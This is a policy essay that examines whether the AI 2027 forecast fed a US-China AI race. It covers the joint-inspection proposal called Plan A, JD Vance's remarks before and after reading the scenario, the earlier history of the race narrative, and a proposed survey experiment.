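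Alexander, in *Introducing Plan A* (2026), calls joint regulation with China the "linchpin" of the plan and explains how it could work between governments that don't trust each other. The two governments would jointly control the supply of new chips, which partly solves the problem he had raised in November. They would also track down existing chips and move them to data centres that the other side can inspect. The AI Futures Project estimates that this would account for 98.5 per cent of existing chips. A government that secretly trained AI on the remaining 1.5 per cent would need more than a decade to reach a runaway acceleration of AI research, so the deal would delay that acceleration, though not indefinitely. China also has reasons to agree. It shares some of America's fears about AI, and because it is losing the race, an enforced tie would improve its position.

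The plan concedes a good deal to the critics. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* says its authors don't expect the winner of the race to have much of a lead, or to slow down alone for safety. The slowdown ending depends on an American company doing that. The authors also now describe AI 2027 as a prediction of "either extinction or irreversible concentration of power", so the slowdown ending, which readers might have taken for the happy one, counts as a bad outcome. Plan A spreads AI among many companies, which is much closer to what Buterin wanted than the slowdown ending, where one company holds half the world's computing power.

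The authors have not conceded that AI 2027 was a bad forecast or that it made anyone race. Plan A is consistent with AI 2027, in which China wants an agreement in August 2027 and again in November, and the Americans let both chances go. It also treats the rivalry as real, since its inspections are meant to catch governments that cheat. Tóth Csaba, a reader who commented on the announcement, objected that politicians see AI and China as separate issues, and that only people who have adopted the AI safety community's framework connect them. If he is right, Plan A spreads the same connection that critics object to in AI 2027, though it would be hard to propose a treaty with China without making that connection.

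Kokotajlo discussed the rivalry again in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a podcast episode that Dwarkesh Patel released on 27 November 2026. He debated Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind who thinks it is too early to pause. Erdil gives about a 20 per cent chance that a runaway acceleration produces AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo puts it above 50 per cent. According to Patel (2026), they nevertheless agreed that the US should "stop antagonizing China" if making superintelligence go well will require some kind of global treaty. The slowdown ending gives some encouragement to officials who expect America to win outright, and they may see no need for a treaty.

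## What JD Vance and other readers did with it

Douthat (2025) interviewed the vice president for *JD Vance on His Faith and Trump’s Most Controversial Policies*, a podcast episode released on 21 May, six days after Kokotajlo's episode of the same podcast. They talked mostly about religion, immigration and trade, and reached AI near the end. Vance said he worried about teenagers coming to prefer chatbots to people, and about a world "where there is no cybersecurity" and nobody's bank account is safe. He then said, "I actually read the paper of the guy that you had on", adding that he hadn't listened to the podcast.

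Vance did not name AI 2027 or its author, but there is little doubt that he meant that paper. Douthat had just mentioned that his last guest was prophesying imminent doom from AI, and that guest was Kokotajlo. Vance's opinion of the paper is less clear. Douthat replied that anyone who had read it had got the gist, then moved on to ask whether the US government could take a pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control, given the arms race. He said he did not mean the "ultimate Skynet scenario", a reference to the AI that turns on humanity in the *Terminator* films. Vance answered that he did not know. If America paused and the People's Republic of China did not, he said, Americans might end up "enslaved to PRC-mediated AI". He added that the American government was not equipped to give moral leadership on AI, and that he hoped the Pope would.

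### Two readings of one answer

The critic who regards AI 2027 as a funding pitch for OpenAI thinks this exchange shows that the scenario failed completely. Vance was the administration's point person on AI and the person the authors most wanted to take a pause seriously, but he worried that a pause would help China. The critic believes that most readers read the scenario as a warning about Chinese competition, and that only people already committed to AI safety think safety is its main subject.

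Another LessWrong commenter found the same answer encouraging. The commenter argued that American policymakers have treated China as a rival for over a decade, and their first thought about any new technology is that the United States must get ahead in it. So a vice president who doesn't dismiss a pause seems to have understood something about losing control of AI, and it is reasonable for him to ask whether China would pause too. The critic replied that policymakers who have to choose between pausing and beating China always choose to beat China, so anyone who wanted to turn them against regulation would offer them that choice.

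Both readings infer a lot from a few sentences. Douthat raised both the pause and the arms race in his question, so Vance brought up neither the pause nor China on his own. The outcome he feared doesn't happen in either ending of the scenario. He could have picked up that fear from the suspense of the plot, or almost anywhere in Washington.

Vance's doubt was also about a pause by one side. Douthat did not ask him about a joint pause with inspections, like the one the authors later proposed in AI 2040: Plan A, and an official could give Vance's answer and still support such a deal. The critic is right that offering only a choice between pausing and winning favours winning, but an official who asks whether China would pause has at least identified what a treaty would need to settle.

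Vance's answer about jobs in the same interview is better evidence of what he took from his reading. He recalled predictions in the 1970s that cash machines would put bank tellers out of work, and said there are more tellers today than when the machines arrived. He expected AI to let truck drivers sleep more and earn more. Douthat pointed out that this implied a fairly slow pace of change, and Vance agreed. That view is hard to reconcile with AI 2027, in which AI takes over its own research within about two years. Vance, the scenario's most powerful known reader, had apparently not accepted its timetable, which counts against the charge of hype, at least in his case.

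### Vance before and after

Vance had set out his views on AI seven weeks before AI 2027 appeared. On 11 February 2025 he told a summit in Paris that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety (Shivaram, 2025). He said the future of AI would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety" but by building things such as power plants and chip factories (The Washington Times, 2025). He also warned against excessive regulation (Adamson and Madhani, 2025). The United States declined to join a declaration on responsible AI that more than 60 nations signed, including China, even though it was a loose pledge that would not have slowed anyone down.

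Vance was already eager to win the AI race, and his later statements don't show that AI 2027 made him more so. In 2025 he said AI would probably both help and hurt people, and that the aim should be to get more of the good and less of the bad. According to Axios' *Anthropic tries to defuse White House backlash* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, quoted this remark and wrote that it perfectly captured the company's view.

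The largest visible change came in April 2026, a year after the scenario. Anthropic had built a model, Mythos, that could find and exploit security flaws in important software by itself. TheWrap's *JD Vance Holds AI Wake-Up Call With Tech CEOs* reports that Vance grew more concerned after a White House briefing on Mythos. He then held a call with Amodei, Elon Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and the heads of Google and Microsoft, and told them, "We all need to work together on this." Reuters' *Vance, Bessent questioned tech giants on AI security before Anthropic's Mythos release* (2026), which relays a CNBC story, describes what may be the same call or an earlier one, in which Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent asked company heads about the security of their models and how to respond to cyberattacks.

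The administration also reportedly asked Anthropic to pause the expansion of access to Mythos, which about 40 companies could already use, and considered an executive order to create formal oversight of the most advanced models. The requested pause applied to who could use Mythos, not to building more powerful models. Still, Vance had not been sure the government could pause, and within a year it was asking for a limited pause after a demonstration of what one model could do.

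AI 2027 may have prepared Vance for this. In Rome he had mentioned the paper straight after describing a world without cybersecurity, and Alexander had predicted that hacking would be the first AI danger to frighten governments. If the scenario did contribute to his worry, it made him more careful, the opposite of what the critics allege. But the briefing is a simpler explanation for the call, which came soon after it.

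Vance's new caution did not lead him to support a slowdown. In September 2026, leaders at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google backed a coordinated slowdown on safety grounds, and President Trump refused. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) attributes the refusal to Trump's view of AI as a contest with China for geopolitical leadership. *JD Vance rejects calls to slow AI development* (Sunil, 2026) reports that Vance wondered why the companies were asking for regulation and called their efforts a "Trojan horse". He did want Congress and the White House to agree on rules, as long as they dealt with the risks and kept the United States ahead of China, according to *Vance questions AI firms’ push for regulation* (IANS, 2026).

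At the end of that month he dismissed the fear that AI could become a Skynet, seizing nuclear weapons and unleashing killer robots, but warned that the most powerful models already posed serious cybersecurity risks (IANS, *AI won't become Skynet, says Vance*, 2026). His other worries are mostly cultural. Axios' *Vance sees some "spiritual dark energy" around AI* quotes him on a burial ceremony for a retired AI model, which made him very uncomfortable, and on people who ask AI for marital advice, which he called "kind of satanic". These worries resemble what he had told Douthat about chatbots and have little to do with AI 2027.

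In public, Vance wanted America to lead in AI both before and after he read AI 2027, and he has not adopted its main warning. The critics' most prominent example therefore shows that the scenario failed to persuade a reader, not that it made him want to race. Vance may privately believe more of AI 2027 than he lets on, because a vice president's public remarks follow the president's line.

### A race that was already under way

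The day after Trump's inauguration in January 2025, Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, bought a full-page ad in *The Washington Post* telling the new president, "America Must Win the AI War." AI 2027 came out ten weeks later. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces the idea to 2017, when China announced a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030. That same year, Altman told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that Altman had been making a sales pitch.

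Companies later used the argument for many purposes. Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook warned the Senate in 2018 that limits on American work in areas such as facial recognition would let Chinese competitors get ahead. In 2021 a national commission full of industry insiders, chaired by former Google chief Eric Schmidt, called for the Pentagon to spend five times as much on AI. Opponents of a California bill that would have required safety tests told voters in 2024 that it would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI's comments on Trump's AI Action Plan mention China more than 30 times.

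Before AI 2027, policymakers in Washington had also seen a forecast that openly recommended racing. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner, another former OpenAI researcher, argued that the free world's survival depended on beating China to AGI, and called for a trillion-dollar build-out of computing power and energy. AI 2027 shares many of that essay's assumptions but disclaims its recommendation. Transformer's account of the race narrative, which runs into 2026, discusses Aschenbrenner at some length but does not mention AI 2027.

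AI 2027 could still have worsened a race that had already begun, because it gave officials a vivid picture of stolen models and a two-month lead. But if that picture had shaped policy, one would expect the administration to tighten its controls on chips, since a chip shortage holds DeepCent back in the scenario. Several of Trump's advisers leaned the other way. David Sacks, then the White House AI czar, argued that it was better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than to give China a reason to make its own. Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". Such officials want to win a race for market share, in which the world uses American technology, and they can want that without believing anything in AI 2027. Vance is the best-documented reader of the scenario in that government, and he does not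 cite it as a reason to race.

The race story as a whole is more open to the charge of self-fulfilment than AI 2027 is. Transformer argues that China is mostly not racing towards AGI. Its main AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, focuses on spreading existing AI through the economy and does not mention AGI or superintelligence. Nor has the government made a concerted effort to centralise computing power, which the General Secretary in AI 2027 begins to do in mid-2026. American talk of a race could help to start the Chinese effort that it assumes. Samm Sacks, a senior fellow at the think tank New America, was at a conference in Shanghai when the White House's Action Plan came out in the summer of 2025. A Chinese participant complained to the conference that the plan's first line, about a race for "global dominance", made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails.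 This is one anecdote, and it concerns the White House's language rather than AI 2027, but it shows how American talk of a race could push China towards one.

### What early Chinese readers saw

A small study of nine Chinese-language items about AI 2027, most of them from 4 to 7 April 2025, found that many left out the race between the United States and China. A Chinese reader of one of those items would have learned about superhuman AI, and perhaps about human extinction, but not that a Chinese company steals an American model in the scenario. This is some evidence that AI 2027 did not spread the idea of a race in China, at least through early coverage.

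Nine items are enough to show that people could retell the story without the rivalry, which undercuts any claim that the two are inseparable. But nine is too few to estimate reliably how common this was. If five of the nine had omitted the race, a 95 per cent confidence interval for the share of all coverage that omitted it would run from about 21 to 86 per cent, even with a random sample. Coverage from the first few days may also differ from what came later, and Chinese officials can read the original in English. Omitting the rivalry also works against the authors, because it removes the Chinese treaty offers that American leaders turn down.

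### An experiment nobody seems to have run

Critics and defenders of AI 2027 disagree about how it affects readers. An experiment could measure this, but nobody appears to have published one that tests whether scenarios like this, or talk of a race with China, change support for a pause.

A researcher could assign people at random to one of four texts of similar length:

- a neutral article about AI
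- the race ending as published
- the race ending with DeepCent rewritten as a second American company, just as close behind
- the slowdown ending as published

Afterwards everyone would answer the same questions. Should the United States pause development of more powerful AI even if China does not? Should it pause if China agrees and inspectors can check? Should it spend more to stay ahead of China? How likely are humans to lose control of AI, and how soon?

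The third text matters most because it keeps the danger and the time pressure but removes the foreign rival. If the critics are right, people who read the published race ending will support a pause by America alone less than people who read the rewritten one. The stronger claim, that AI 2027 does net harm, would require readers of the published race ending to support such a pause less than readers of the neutral article do. The authors would hope for the opposite. Readers might also become both more afraid of AI and more eager to beat China, which could raise support for a joint pause while lowering support for pausing alone. Responses to the slowdown ending would show whether reading about an American victory makes people more willing to race, as critics of the plot suspect.

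The study would need about 1,560 people in each group, or some 6,200 across all four, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in support from 50 to 55 per cent between two groups at the usual 5 per cent significance level. Surveying the same people again a month later would also be worthwhile, since the effect of a frightening story may fade.

Ordinary readers also don't decide whether a country pauses. Testing congressional staff would be a better way to check the charge about governments, but far fewer of them would take part. With about 385 people in each group, a researcher could reliably detect only a shift of roughly ten points or more, and staff who have spent years hearing that America must beat China may not change their views that much after reading one story.
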